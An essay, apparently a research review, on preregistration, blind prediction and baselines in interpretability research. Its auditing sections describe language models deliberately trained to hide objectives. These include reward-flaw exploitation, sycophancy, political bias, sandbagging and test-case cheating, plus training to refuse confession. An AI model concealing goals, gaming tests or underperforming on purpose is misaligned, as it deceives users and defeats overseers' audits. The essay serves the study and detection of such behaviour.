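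The planes with two active features had about a quarter less curvature than the comparison planes. On Richards's logarithmic scale, the prediction required a difference above 0.223, but the measured difference was −0.294, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.440 to −0.149. Without a registration, someone could easily have written a paper explaining why meaningful directions should be flatter and presented the result as a success.

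Richards did not do this, and did not conclude that meaning reduces curvature, because the active features were also the most strongly active ones, so strength could explain the difference. A check added after the plan was frozen showed that distortion in the measuring procedure accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in the gap. The registration makes it credible that the effect in this experiment was the opposite of the one predicted, but does little to explain why.

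The plan also used the verdict "falsified" whenever the whole interval fell below the threshold of 0.223, so an effect of zero, measured precisely enough, would have received the same verdict as a reversal. Richards recorded a second hypothesis, about the effect of magnitude, as falsified although its interval, −0.227 to 0.039, included zero. Separate verdicts for "no effect worth mentioning" and "the opposite effect" would have avoided this ambiguity.

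### A locked test, opened once

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tested whether a language model that picks one of two routes also holds information about the route it rejects. Sion gave the model the rules of a small maze-like graph, and it answered A or B. From the model's activations just before the answer, a probe predicted which of six candidates was the second stop on the rejected route. The graphs were paired so that the rejected route differed, and a pair counted as a success only if the probe was right on both graphs. Random guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 36, or 2.8 per cent.

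Sion built in several checks before this test. The plan required at least 70 per cent accuracy on easy graphs, because there's little point in looking for a model's representation of the alternatives if it can't solve the graphs. The first model got 9 out of 16, and Sion stopped work on it. Two much larger models also failed. The fourth, Gemma-4-31B, solved 60 out of 60 easy graphs and 48 out of 60 of the harder ones used in the main test. An audit also found that, in all 300 pilot graphs, the original target was the stop with the smallest reward printed in the prompt. Sion replaced the target before examining any activations.

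In development, the probe was right on 3.0 per cent of pairs, while a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's answer, but no activations, was right on 15.6 per cent. Sion had already frozen the plan by then, but still ran the final test, on 293 pairs from graphs that nobody had used for training or tuning. The probe scored 2.0 per cent and the baseline 19.5 per cent. The plan required the probe to beat four baselines, and it beat only one. Sion recorded the criterion as not met and never used the locked data again.

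All the later analyses used other data, and Sion labelled them exploratory. They soon revealed a flaw in the probe. It represented each candidate stop by its name out of context, and with those representations it couldn't reliably identify even stops that the prompt stated outright, so it was very unlikely to find one that the model had only considered. The registered test therefore provided very little evidence about the model.

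A positive control would have caught this. The plan required a check of the model's competence but not of the probe's. If it had required the probe to identify a stop on the chosen route before trying the rejected route, the probe would have failed on the development data, and Sion could have fixed it before opening the locked test.

A better probe, which represented each stop by the model's activations on the stop's name, got 69 per cent of pairs right in development. A control that identified the stop on the chosen route and then picked the other one got 82 per cent. This worked because only two stops in each graph were at the right distance, one on each route. Sion had already written a protocol for a new confirmatory test, but withdrew it because a pass would not have shown that the model represented the rejected route.

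The next design removed the shortcut by keeping the chosen route and the candidates the same within each pair of graphs and changing only the correct continuation of the rejected route. Sion first planned to count a pair as correct if the probe got both graphs right, and assumed that guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time, which would be true if the two guesses were independent. But the correct answers in a pair are always opposites, so a probe that has no information about them but always gives opposite answers will get both right half the time. In a simulation of such a probe, the planned test gave a false positive every time. Sion replaced that test with one on single graphs before collecting the data.

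This time the test also included a positive control, which required the probe to identify the first stop on the chosen route at least 80 per cent of the time. The probe's accuracy was 39.9 per cent, so Sion called the first result inconclusive rather than negative. With more training data and a different layer, accuracy on the control rose to 88.6 per cent. The same probe then identified the rejected continuation 52.1 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing (p = 0.18).

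Sion decided against another confirmatory test because, even with 600 groups of graphs, it would have had only about a 35 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one seen in development. The project ended with one failed registered prediction and an exploratory analysis that found no sign of the rejected route under stricter conditions, but neither result shows that the model doesn't represent that route.

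### Can validity gates hide failures?

A researcher who can declare a prediction unscoreable can avoid recording a failure. Li and Sreedhar voided 8 of their 42 predictions, and 65 per cent of the remaining 34 passed. The pass rate would be 52 per cent if all eight counted as failures and 71 per cent if they all counted as passes. Researchers who use gates should report this range, which takes one line and shows how much the gates could affect the pass rate.

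The gates don't seem to have protected the theory in this case, since the two voided predictions about weakening the pronoun rule would both have passed if scored. The program that counted supporting sentences in the web text found none for girls' names, because the model's vocabulary split those names into several tokens. Li and Sreedhar could plausibly have argued that this made the two predictions about frequency unscoreable, but they recorded both as failures.

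Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, dealt with the problem by counting exclusions as failures. The experiment tested whether a change that turns one operation into another for numbers would do the same for letters. Shan recorded a model's activations when it was asked for the number before 3 and the number after 3, then added the difference to its activations when it was asked for the letter after "i". If the change carried over, the answer should shift from "j" towards "h".

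An earlier version of the study had failed its own screening test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave only 61 per cent of 720 answers in exactly the required form, so Shan called off the planned intervention. She then redesigned the experiment and froze a new plan. The screen had looked only at the model's answers, so she hadn't yet seen any result that she could fit the new design to.

The new plan listed 36 combinations of prompt wording, domain and operation. Five passed the first stage and three passed the confirmation stage, but only one passed both. Of the four that passed only the first stage, two failed the statistical test at confirmation. For the other two, the model answered too few confirmation questions correctly for them to qualify, so under the plan they counted as having a p-value of 1. Shan also left out the two combinations that passed only the confirmation stage.

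For the prediction that survived, the intervention recovered about 55 per cent of the full change from one operation to the other. A control using the wrong operation recovered about 29 per cent, so about half of the effect was not specific to the operation. Shan later repeated the test with different software and got the same estimates and p-values. This is good evidence that the code works, but it adds no new data. She kept the plan in a private record, so readers cannot verify the order of events for themselves.

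A gate can also remove a result that the author would like to keep. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) studied steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Researchers usually choose the steering strength in ordinary chat and then use it in agents, which are models that work through a task with tools. Pinto increased the strength step by step in both settings and compared the strengths that produced half of the full effect.

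The largest shift towards a higher strength for agents came from an unreliable curve fit. The effect rose almost to its maximum and then reversed as the agent's output became incoherent, which distorted the fit. A simpler estimate from the same data gave a shift in the opposite direction. Pinto dropped the case under a rule in the plan that excluded curves whose midpoint lay beyond the strength at which steering could no longer be distinguished from a random push.

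### Commitments that nobody carried out

Pinto registered a method for predicting how much the half-effect strength would change in a new model. The method failed on models that had not been used to develop it, and the paper reports it as refuted. The paper also lists commitments that were never carried out, which few authors do.

Pinto designed, registered and estimated the cost of an experiment to test whether editing an agent's instructions changes the steering strength it needs, but never ran it. Without it, the study can describe the difference between chat and agents but can't show what causes it. Part of the registered rule for admitting a model to the study required steering to beat random directions of the same size, but the code never applied this check. When Pinto applied it afterwards, it removed one case, which had not shown a clear shift.

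The plan also described some outcomes that no program in the repository could return. This is a serious fault, because readers will assume that a registered outcome was possible. If the analysis code cannot report that a prediction failed for a particular reason, then that reason can't count against the prediction, whatever the data look like.

Li and Sreedhar guarded against this in their experiments on weakening and restoring the rule. They wrote a second scoring program from the text of the registration, without using the first program's code, and ran both on made-up results. The two programs' outputs had to match on all 19 verdicts before anyone read the real data. If the made-up results include an example of every outcome in the plan, this check will also reveal any outcome the code can't produce.

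Even so, their plan left some terms undefined. One prediction about the "an" rule was that a control would fail, and another was that unrelated abilities would stay within noise. Li and Sreedhar had to define "fail" and "within noise" when they scored the predictions. They logged both definitions, which they chose before calculating the verdicts but after the training runs had finished. Scoring made-up results at registration would have forced them to settle the definitions sooner.

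### What did registration cost?

These studies needed little computing. Li and Sreedhar trained 83 networks in about 36 hours of processor time on one type of graphics card. Sion spent about $4.24 on cloud computing, including failed attempts. Shan used one consumer graphics card, and Richards used an Apple computer. Most of this computing would have been needed even without registration.

Some of the work was specific to the confirmatory design. Li and Sreedhar used 18 of their 83 runs, and about 8 of the 36 hours, on networks reserved for a later blind replication. They had not looked at any of these networks when they published. Sion had to generate and process a second set of 4,800 graphs for the locked test, which took less than 18 minutes and cost 75 cents.

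The larger burden is probably on the researcher's time. A researcher can also use up locked data on a bad instrument, as Sion discovered. This didn't matter much for computer-generated graphs, because the program could make more. It would matter a great deal for a scarce set of human-labelled examples, or for a network that took months to train.

### Is the field too young for this?

Many interpretability researchers don't yet know what they should measure, so a plan that fixes the measure in advance may fix the wrong one. Much of their work is also qualitative. They look at examples and describe the patterns they notice. Anthropic's essay *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024) defends this approach by arguing that rich, unexpected structure is hard to explain as a measurement artefact. If a feature responds to Arabic text in hundreds of varied passages and to almost nothing else, registering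 a threshold in advance would add little to what the examples already show.

The registered studies give this objection some support. Sion froze a probe that couldn't read a name printed in the prompt, Li and Sreedhar froze a counter that couldn't find girls' names in web text, and Richards froze a measure that may partly reflect distortion in the procedure. In each case, a few more weeks of informal work on the instrument might have been more useful than the registered test. Sion learned more about the problem from the exploratory work than from the registered test.

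But registration didn't prevent any of that exploratory work. It only stopped Sion from presenting it as confirmation, which is what Nosek and colleagues want it to do. A young field will have more exploration and fewer confirmatory tests. That is a reason to register less often, but not to treat exploration and confirmation as the same.

A real pattern can also be misread. The improved probe found the rejected stop in 69 per cent of pairs, far too often to be chance, but a control that used only the chosen route did even better. The probe may therefore have inferred the rejected stop from the chosen route, rather than from any representation of the rejected route in the model. Looking at more examples would not have revealed this, because the examples fitted both explanations equally well. The probes that read sentiment from a randomised BERT were misleading in much the same way.

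A registered prediction also doesn't have to be a precise number. Li and Sreedhar were most successful at predicting which rules would survive and which way an edit would push them. They were least successful at predicting exactly how far or where, and no theory was good enough to supply those numbers. A researcher who has found a head by looking at examples can register the prediction that removing it will hurt name completion more than removing a similar head. This prediction requires no theory of the effect's size, and it could still be wrong.

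The objection is a good reason to avoid registering numbers that are little more than guesses, and to keep a test locked until the instrument has passed a positive control, but it does much less to justify claiming that an attention head has a particular function without ever having made a prediction that could fail.

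## What do blind predictions show about a method?

A single registered prediction tests one claim, but a series of blind predictions can also show how far to trust the person, explanation or method that produced them.

Researchers can test how well they understand a network by forecasting the results of experiments they haven't seen. If someone uses an explanation to forecast what the network will do, the score is meant to measure how good the explanation is. Organisers can also hide a mechanism or a trained-in behaviour in a network and count how often a method finds it. These scores mean little without a baseline, the score a much simpler approach would get on the same test.

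### Forecasts about a mouse in a maze

In 2023, a researcher who posts as TurnTrout invited readers of the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, to predict the results of a project before he published them. His team was studying a 15-layer network that steers a mouse through a maze towards cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner area. The team wanted to know what the network would do when the cheese was somewhere else.

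The team had already finished the first round of experiments, and each member had written down predictions along the way. TurnTrout promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive. He asked readers to describe how the mouse would behave and to give probabilities for specific findings. For example, he asked how likely it was that the team could patch activations to make the mouse reach the cheese 50, 70, 90 or 99 per cent less often, without making it reach the top-right corner much less often.

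Two readers who replied at length both expected the mouse to head for the top right unless the cheese was nearby. One of them, who had already heard a little about the results, guessed that "nearby" meant within about five squares, and that straight-line distance would matter rather than path length. He gave a 75 per cent chance that the team would be unable to easily redirect the mouse to a range of chosen places in most mazes. The other gave probabilities of 92, 85, 70 and 55 per cent for the four levels of patching.

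*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* reported that the mouse did often go to the top right and sometimes to the cheese. To see what determined where the mouse went, the team fitted a statistical model to 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 more. Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the model accounted for path length, as TurnTrout had predicted, but path length mattered more. The strongest factor was how close the cheese was to the top-right corner.

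One result had the opposite sign from what the team expected. Controlling for the other factors, the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese the further it was from the top-right corner when it had to choose. The team said they didn't fully understand why.

The statistical model predicted the outcome correctly in 83.3 per cent of the test mazes. But the mouse reached the cheese in 69.1 per cent of them, so always predicting "cheese" would have been right that often. Using the four factors improved on that accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

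The team found that changing a single activation, out of tens of thousands, could draw the mouse to a chosen spot. TurnTrout had a hunch that this would work, but he was so eager to try it that he didn't record a prediction first. It worked reliably in the upper right of the maze and less well elsewhere. The reader who had predicted that the mouse would not be easy to redirect was therefore partly wrong. It's hard to say how wrong, because the question depended on the meaning of "easily" and on a count of mazes, and the team had not yet measured how well the pattern held across mazes.

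Other questions were also hard to score. Several asked what the team "will conclude", and one reader wrote "conclude what you want" instead of giving a probability. The other reader misread a set of questions about how often the network's preferred move would match its own estimate of the best move. He gave a 30 per cent chance that they would match at least 25 per cent of the time and a 45 per cent chance that they would match at least 50 per cent of the time, which is contradictory because the first case includes the second. His five answers add up to 100 per cent, so he had probably given the probability of each range separately. A trial run with one or two forecasters would have exposed both problems.

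### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is calibrated if the events she calls 80 per cent likely happen about 80 per cent of the time. The Brier score measures the accuracy of her probabilities by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

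Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. Suppose an event has a true probability of *q* and the forecaster says *p*. Her expected cost is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The first term on the right is the penalty for poor calibration, and the second is the unavoidable cost of an uncertain event. If her 80 per cent forecasts come true only 70 per cent of the time, she pays 0.22 on average. She would have paid 0.21 if she had said 70 per cent. The penalty for being overconfident by ten points is therefore only 0.01, and it is easy to miss unless someone checks calibration separately.

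Good calibration isn't enough to show that a forecaster understands the network either. Someone who gave the mouse a 69 per cent chance of reaching the cheese in every maze would have been almost perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.21, without knowing anything about how the mazes differ. A forecaster who claims to understand the network needs a lower score than that.

It takes many forecasts to measure calibration. If a calibrated forecaster makes 20 forecasts at 80 per cent, the share that come true has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or about 9 percentage points. She could easily get only 14 right. To have an 80 per cent chance of telling a forecaster whose true rate is 70 per cent from one whose rate is 80 per cent, with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, we need

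*n* = ((1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / 0.1)² ≈ 140.

Li and Sreedhar's 42 predictions about the pronoun rule would have been too few for this, even if they had attached a probability to each.

The calculation also assumes that the forecasts are independent. The four forecasts about patching the mouse's network were not, because all four depended on how much the team's best edit reduced visits to the cheese. An edit that reduces visits by 99 per cent also reduces them by 90, 70 and 50. The reader who answered 92, 85, 70 and 55 would have had an average Brier score of 0.08 if the best edit had reduced visits by 99 per cent, and 0.59 if it had reduced them by only 40 per cent.

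Few interpretability researchers will ever make 140 independent forecasts about circuits, but collecting that many is much easier when a program makes them.

### Explanations that forecast behaviour

If an explanation of a network is right, it should help someone predict what the network will do in cases the explanation wasn't built from. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (ICML 2026), Bugaud makes prediction the first of three stages for establishing a claim about a mechanism. First, the researcher derives a prediction from the mechanism and registers the rule for making it before generating the test data. Second, the researcher intervenes on the mechanism, with controls. Third, the researcher checks whether the claim holds under new conditions without retuning anything.

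Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, simple recurrent networks that read a sequence one step at a time and carry a set of numbers forward as memory. The proposed mechanism involved dimensions of that memory that don't vary with the input. Bugaud tested the predictions blind on 300 fresh networks and got an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.97. This means that, given one network with the predicted property and one without, the rule would score the first higher 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

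At the threshold Bugaud had registered, 97.8 per cent of the networks the rule flagged had the property (precision), and the rule flagged 92.0 per cent of the networks that had it (recall). If 100 of the 300 networks had the property, the rule would have found 92 of them and wrongly flagged about two others.

What counts as good precision and recall depends on how common the property is. If 90 per cent of networks had it, flagging every network would give a precision of 90 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent. AUROC doesn't have this weakness, but an easily obtained measurement unrelated to the mechanism, such as a network's final training error, might still predict the property. The rule should also have to predict it better than such measurements do.

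The thresholds could at least reject a hypothesis, since 13 of 15 candidates failed them. In the second stage, Bugaud altered the proposed mechanism in 393 cases and broke the behaviour every time. The claim also held in all 160 cases when Bugaud scaled the problem up to 12.5 times its original size. Testing on hundreds of networks is practical for small recurrent networks but not for large language models, though this doesn't determine how many networks a claim needs.

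Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a smaller test on features in a language model. When someone asks the model for the colour of grass, two features that seem to represent "green" become active. They respond to similar texts and promote similar words, but only one changes the answer when the researchers suppress it. The researchers then looked at which later features each one connects to. The ineffective feature connects mostly to features for writing colours as codes, such as 00FF00 for green. The other connects to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green".

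This explanation led to the new prediction that suppressing the ineffective feature would change the answer to a question about colour codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed the feature, the model gave the code for blue instead.

To see whether connections help more generally, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's output on a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one. They scored each ranking from 0 (correct feature first) to 1 (correct feature last), so a random ranking would average 0.5.

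| Information about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The connections seem to help, but ten groups is a very small sample. Each group was ranked several times in different orders, which removes the effect of order but doesn't add new groups. If Opus had picked a random ranking for each group and repeated it every time, the average over ten groups would have a standard error of about 0.12, and Opus would score 0.381 or better about one time in six. Comparing the conditions group by group would be more sensitive. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

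The choice of groups also affects the baseline. The researchers chose features that looked alike in their activating texts and promoted words, so those two kinds of information could hardly have distinguished them. The experiment shows that connections may help when the usual descriptions fail, but not how much they would add for features chosen at random, where those descriptions might do well on their own.

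### High scores without reading the explanation

A large language model can contain millions of features, so researchers often use one language model to write an explanation of each feature and another to score it. In one common test, the scorer is given the explanation and a short text with some tokens marked, and it outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. If the explanation is good, the output should be "yes" when the feature is active on those tokens and "no" when it isn't.

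Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked at 1,001 runs of this test from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features and their explanations. The runs covered 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. The language models doing the scoring averaged 0.838 in balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the accuracy on texts where the feature is active and on texts where it isn't. Guessing gives 0.5.

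Chen then tried a rule that answers yes whenever the middle token is marked, and never reads the explanation. It scored 0.979.

The rule works because of how the software built the test. It cut each active example from a longer text as 17 tokens centred on the place where the feature was strongest, so the strongest token was in the middle 91.3 per cent of the time. For inactive examples, it randomly chose which tokens to mark but reset the random seed each time, so the marks fell in the same places in every example and almost never in the middle.

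Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced them. If the marks on the inactive examples had fallen at random, the rule would have scored 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models (p = 0.16). But a second rule, which only counts the marks and so doesn't depend on where they fall, scored 0.969.

The language models may not have used the same shortcuts. For each of three scorers, Chen found 16 examples where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer. Each scorer accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 active examples and rejected all 5 inactive ones, so it rarely followed the rule. Sixteen examples are too few to be sure, and the scorers tended to be more accurate on features where counting the marks worked better.

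Chen also registered a test of whether the position of the strongest token distorts the ranking of features. It used a different scoring task, in which a commercial model called Jev predicts how active a feature is on each token. Jev's scores for 49 features on the stored texts had a correlation of 0.512 with the scores of a rule that always picks the middle token, and 0.732 with Jev's own scores on new texts cut at random positions, where that rule doesn't work. Under the registered rule, Chen would have reported harm to the ranking only if the first correlation had been clearly higher than the second. So the published rankings may be sound even though the scores are weak evidence of how good the explanations are.

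A better test is to shuffle the explanations among the features and score them again. On the texts cut at random positions, Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the feature's real activity when Jev was given the right explanation, and 0.013 when it was given a shuffled one. A smaller open model scored 0.194 and 0.019. Both drops must come from the explanations, because nothing else changed.

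The features also need a baseline. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which sparse autoencoders whose features had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score on those evaluations is therefore weak evidence that training found anything meaningful in the network.

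### Circuits with a known design

All of these tests check whether an explanation predicts something, but not whether it describes the true mechanism. Somebody has to know the true mechanism to check that.

InterpBench is a 2024 benchmark of small transformers with known circuits. As Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, its designers start with short programs for tasks such as counting, sorting or matching, and compile each program into a transformer. Compiled transformers have very unnatural weights, so the designers train a new transformer to use the same circuit, penalising any contribution from components outside it. The new transformer looks more like an ordinary trained network, but the designers still know which component does what.

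According to Khan and colleagues, the 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores a proposed circuit on two measures of faithfulness to the full network. This requires no hidden answer, so researchers can use it on ordinary language models. But faithfulness depends on the choice of ablation, as Miller and colleagues found with the name-completion circuit. Two circuits with few connections in common can also be equally faithful.

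Both benchmarks test how well a method identifies which components belong to a circuit. Khan and colleagues built a test of the next step, explaining what each component does. They took 84 of the InterpBench circuits and used the original programs to write a correct description of each of the 163 components. They also gave each component one of five labels, such as "mapper" for one that transforms a value or "aggregator" for one that combines information from several positions.

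They then asked language-model agents to explain the circuits. For each component, the agent observes its activity, proposes a hypothesis, and writes down what result would support or refute it. The agent does all this before it writes and runs code to intervene on the component. If the result refutes the hypothesis, the agent proposes another.

| Language model | Correct labels | Description score | Tasks correctly identified | Code that ran without error |
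|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The description score is 1 for a correct description, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one. Two language models scored each description, and Khan and colleagues used the lower score.

The label scores are less impressive than they look because the labels are easy to guess. Of the 163 components, 72 are mappers, so an agent that always answered "mapper" would be right 44 per cent of the time. An agent could do better by looking only at the type of component. The circuits contain 43 attention components and 120 neuron blocks. Likewise, 43 components are labelled aggregator or router, and 120 have one of the other three labels. If the labels do divide by component type, an agent could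 call every attention component an aggregator and every neuron block a mapper, and get 104 of 163 right. That is 64 per cent without running any experiments, only three points below Qwen and 15 below the best agent.

The descriptions are harder to guess, and even the best agents averaged less than 0.6 on them. Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models usually began with a reasonable hypothesis but went wrong later, through incomplete tests, failed code, or hypotheses they never resolved. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only about half of its code ran. Writing down the expected result first is good practice, but it didn't make up for a test that was badly designed or never worked. Because the agent can keep proposing hypotheses until one passes, its own verdict is closer to exploration than confirmation.

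Hiding the answer from a language model is harder than hiding it from a person, because the model may have read it during training. Khan and colleagues therefore left out the two name-completion circuits in InterpBench. They also tried the method on Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, using a circuit for adding three numbers that other researchers had published in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of the circuit's 10 components correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 partly. These results are encouraging, but the "true" answers were the other researchers' interpretation, and Khan and colleagues couldn't rule out that Claude or GPT had already seen it.

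### Finding a hidden behaviour

In an auditing game, organisers train a language model to do something undesirable, and auditors have to identify that behaviour rather than a circuit. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that rewarded it, then asked four teams to investigate without telling them the objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the teams found it. The teams' techniques included sparse autoencoders.

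Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate from about 20 to 99 per cent. The organisers also can't repeat the game with people who already know the answer. They would need many more teams, some with access to the model's internals and some without, to find out what that access adds. In another game that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, auditors who could use only the models' inputs and outputs failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

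Sheshadri and colleagues made the test repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests, or arguing against AI regulation. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model, then submitted ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. It repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

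With only an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. This is a much better baseline than zero, because some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in normal conversation, and an agent with ten guesses can succeed by luck.

The best tools didn't look inside the model. In one, a second language model wrote many different openings for a text, and the target model continued them without the usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. Two similar tools reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent.

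The results for tools that read or change activations depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. They taught some models a behaviour through documents that described it, and others through example conversations. They also trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. With the weaker method, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on document-trained models and made almost no difference on conversation-trained models. With the stronger method, the tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

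One case shows how much the choice of baseline matters. When the hidden behaviour was opposition to AI regulation, the chat-only agent found it in 1 of 16 runs on one of the document-trained models. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 of 16, a large improvement over chat alone, but two tools that needed no access to the model's internals found it in 15 of 16.

This model was also one of the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop the tools. While adjusting a tool, they checked whether its output was informative about the known behaviour. The people who tuned the agent's tools knew the answer, even though the agent did not, so this case is weaker evidence of how the tools would do on a new model. Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and they had not used any model with that behaviour for development. None of the internal tools helped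 the agent find it, but the agent found it in 14 or 15 runs out of 16 with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation.

A tool can also reveal evidence that the agent fails to use. One model cheated on programming problems by writing answers that passed only the known test cases. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A poor result may therefore be due to the agent as much as the tool.

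All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. Such false alarms could be a serious problem in practice. One tool steered models towards honesty, and they often admitted to misbehaviour they had not been trained to show. The tool also lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3 per cent, well below the chat-only baseline. Researchers could measure the rate of false alarms by adding some models without hidden behaviours and not telling the agent which they were.

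### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

A method can succeed in these tests because the organisers left traces when they planted the answer. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models that had been finetuned to have an unusual belief, habit or secret. They fed each model and its original version random text from the web, and averaged the difference between their activations on the first five tokens. This average difference reflected the planted behaviour even though the text was unrelated to it. When they added the difference to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking, the model answered a request for a joke with a baking recipe.

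An agent that could see these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models. It was over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Minder and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted to training data that was all about one subject. Mixing in ordinary text removed most of the trace, but sometimes the model learned the behaviour less well.

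An undesirable behaviour that emerges during ordinary training probably won't leave such an obvious trace, because the training data cover so many subjects. An auditor may also have no earlier version of the model that lacks the behaviour, and so nothing to subtract.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a behaviour matters. They trained small language models to believe false facts about cakes, to prefer Italian food, or to bring up submarines in military conversations. They planted each behaviour in seven ways. Because a behaviour that appears more often is easier to find by any method, they adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed it about equally often. They also excluded a set of models from the main results because an investigator could often guess the behaviour from ordinary output,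 without any interpretability tool.

Even so, the same tool could do well on one version of a behaviour and badly on another. No way of planting a behaviour made it consistently the easiest to detect across behaviours, tools and models. But working the behaviour into the developer's original training data, the most realistic way, often produced the models that were hardest to read, as did training a second model to imitate the first. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact pattern may not hold for larger ones, but a tool's score clearly depends on how the behaviour was planted.

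The circuits in InterpBench may also be unrepresentative because its designers trained the networks so that components outside the circuit contribute little, and because each circuit follows a program that a person wrote. Ordinary training does not require a network to confine a task to a few components or to divide it into steps that people find natural.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied surprising behaviour in ordinary language models instead of planting it. An AI agent searched the models' responses for such behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B read a piece of code and, in 26 of 30 attempts, answered that a function would return numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared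 in only 1 of 30 attempts.

The results of these experiments served as hidden answers, so nobody had to plant any. Karvonen and colleagues gave a second agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15 points. Even the edits that had little effect were plausible, because the first agent had thought each of them worth testing.

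Some of the predicting agents saw only the conversation. Others could also use one of three tools for reading the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to answer questions about activations, or a model trained to describe them in words. Researchers had used all three tools successfully in auditing games, but none improved the predictions for either of the two models tested. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with predicting agents from three companies, and again after another AI model spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

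The agents paid attention to the tools, whose output sometimes helped but about as often misled them or left out what they needed. Most outputs mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Output from the tool that describes activations in words explicitly identified that part of the prompt as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that worked.

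Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is why the same tools do better on planted behaviours. A model's secret word may show up in its activations without appearing anywhere in the conversation, so an auditor only has to look for something out of place. When the cause is a variable name in the prompt, the auditor can already read that name, so finding it in the activations adds no information.

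Interpretability researchers sometimes reply that the tools are better for suggesting hypotheses than for choosing between them. That claim also has to be tested against a baseline, such as guessing without the tool. Karvonen and colleagues found that in four published cases where a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

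Karvonen and colleagues applied the same reasoning to models that predict their own behaviour. After training on examples of how edits had changed its responses, a model became much better at predicting the effects of new edits. A different model trained on the same examples predicted the first model's behaviour just as well, so the improvement does not by itself show that the first model had learned to inspect its own workings.

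The negative result for the tools has limits. Nobody knows how well a perfect tool could do on this test, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues also kept only behaviours with a clear cause in the prompt, whereas auditors most need help when no simple edit reveals the cause. They let the agents read activations but not change them, because an agent that could intervene might in effect run the experiment it was supposed to predict. That rule excluded ablation and activation patching, the methods researchers use most often to establish circuits. A fair test of those methods might let the agent intervene freely on one set of prompts, then ask it to predict the effects of edits to another set.

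## What population does a statistical test speak for?

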